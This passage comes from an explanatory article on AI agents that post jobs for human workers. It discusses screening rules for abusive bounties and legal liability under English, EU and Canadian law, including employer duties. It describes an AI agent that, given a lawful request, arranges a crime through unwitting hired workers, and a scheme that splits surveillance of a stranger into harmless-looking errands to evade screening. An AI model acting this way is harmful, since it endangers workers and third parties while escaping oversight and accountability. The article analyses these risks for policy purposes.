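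Their table of abuse also lists only 35 bounties, in six classes, which is hard to reconcile with 51 correct flags. If only those 35 were abusive, at least 17 of the 52 flags were wrong, or about a third instead of 2 percent. They didn't count obvious tests and spam as false alarms, although a real platform might have to deal with complaints about those too. It would be fairer to test the same rules on the hundreds of offers from later in 2026, with new people labelling them.

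Mehta and Deshkumar describe the rules as a minimum and acknowledge that a more sophisticated poster could evade them. Screening jobs one at a time also works poorly against a plan whose parts all look harmless. JURIST's commentator imagines several workers who each report one ordinary fact about a stranger's day, unaware that someone is combining them. A platform might notice the plan if it compared all the jobs from one account, but it couldn't see jobs posted elsewhere, and it would have to watch its lawful clients more closely too.

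Mehta and Deshkumar also want the platform to label automated posters accurately, show workers which channel each bounty came through, and warn them about risky types of task. They would limit how fast an account can post and require a person to approve the riskiest bounties. To protect workers, they would stop payers from cancelling payment once people have applied.

RentAHuman already records the channel used to post each job, so showing it to workers would take little effort. Workers would then know when software had posted a job, though not whether a person had decided on it. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has gone further by requiring that people be able to tell when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. It isn't clear how many workers would turn down a job or ask for more money if they knew, though Luna expected to lose good candidates.

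### Who answers for an unlawful job

English law has long treated someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime as guilty of it, as if he had committed it himself. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) cites an old case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but not his wife. Lawyers call someone in her position an "innocent agent".

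This works badly if an AI agent did the planning, because the agent isn't a legal person and the law doesn't recognise it as having intentions. Krook considers several situations, mainly under English law, and reaches roughly these conclusions.

| Situation | Person who instructed the AI agent | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful request, but the AI agent arranges a crime | Not liable | Not liable | Liable only if they knew |
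| Request for a crime | Liable | Possibly, if negligent | Liable if they knew or deliberately avoided knowing |
| Nobody can identify who gave the instructions | Out of reach | Unlikely | Liable only if they knew |
| Several AI agents pass the work down a chain | Depends on what they intended | Very unlikely | Liable only if they knew |

Across five situations and four parties, including the AI agent, Krook finds only one clearly liable party among 20 possibilities. This count understates the law's reach, since five of the 20 concern the AI agent itself and one guilty person is enough for a conviction. The most serious gap is in the first row. If the operator asked for something lawful and the worker suspected nothing, someone may be harmed without anyone having committed a crime.

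Krook suggests that an operator who asks an AI agent to commit one crime would be responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if he foresaw that the agent might commit it. Krook relies on a 1985 judgment, but the UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in 2016, in *R v Jogee*. Foresight is now only evidence of what someone intended, so an operator might escape conviction for the larger crime more easily than Krook implies.

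Krook proposes strict liability, which doesn't require proof of intent, for users and workers who take risks that are common knowledge. He would also make developers strictly liable for some harms to the public, and make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI model's safeguards. He sees little point in punishing the AI agent, because its user could start a new copy and carry on.

Strict liability seems fairer for operators than for workers. The operator chooses the spending limits and can read the agent's messages, while the worker may see only one errand. Krook notes that if the police can't find the operator, they will have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. Making it easier to convict workers would increase that danger and probably discourage honest people from taking small jobs from strangers.

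Victims may find it easier to win in the civil courts, where they often don't need to prove intent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after a chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company whose AI agent hired somebody for a harmful job could expect a similar ruling, but victims can sue only if they can identify the company.

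### Who owes the worker an employer's duties

Even if the job is lawful, the worker needs to know who owes them wages and safe conditions. A commentator in JURIST suggests it could be the developer who built the AI agent, the company that owns the account, or the platform. RentAHuman's terms require the client to pay, so the account's owner is the most likely of the three. Andon Labs avoided the problem by employing Luna's staff itself.

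Many duties, such as paying a minimum wage, also depend on whether the worker is an independent contractor, and courts disagree about this even for companies with human managers. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber closely controlled their fares and routes. A JURIST commentary reports that an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. France's highest court reversed its earlier position in July 2025, after Uber changed its app.

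The commentator argues that AI agents will strengthen workers' claims to be employees, because software specifies tasks exactly and leaves little room for judgement. This is less convincing for a single errand, since a customer who orders a well can specify its depth to the centimetre without employing the digger. In Coase's account, an employer can keep deciding what the worker does next. An AI agent that sets a rota, watches workers through cameras and sends new instructions all day therefore looks much more like an employer than one that pays $10 for a photograph.

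An EU directive on platform work, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, uses a similar test. It presumes that someone is an employee if the platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive covers digital labour platforms but not shops such as Andon Market. If an anonymous client disappears without paying, the directive doesn't help the worker recover the money unless national law makes the platform pay.
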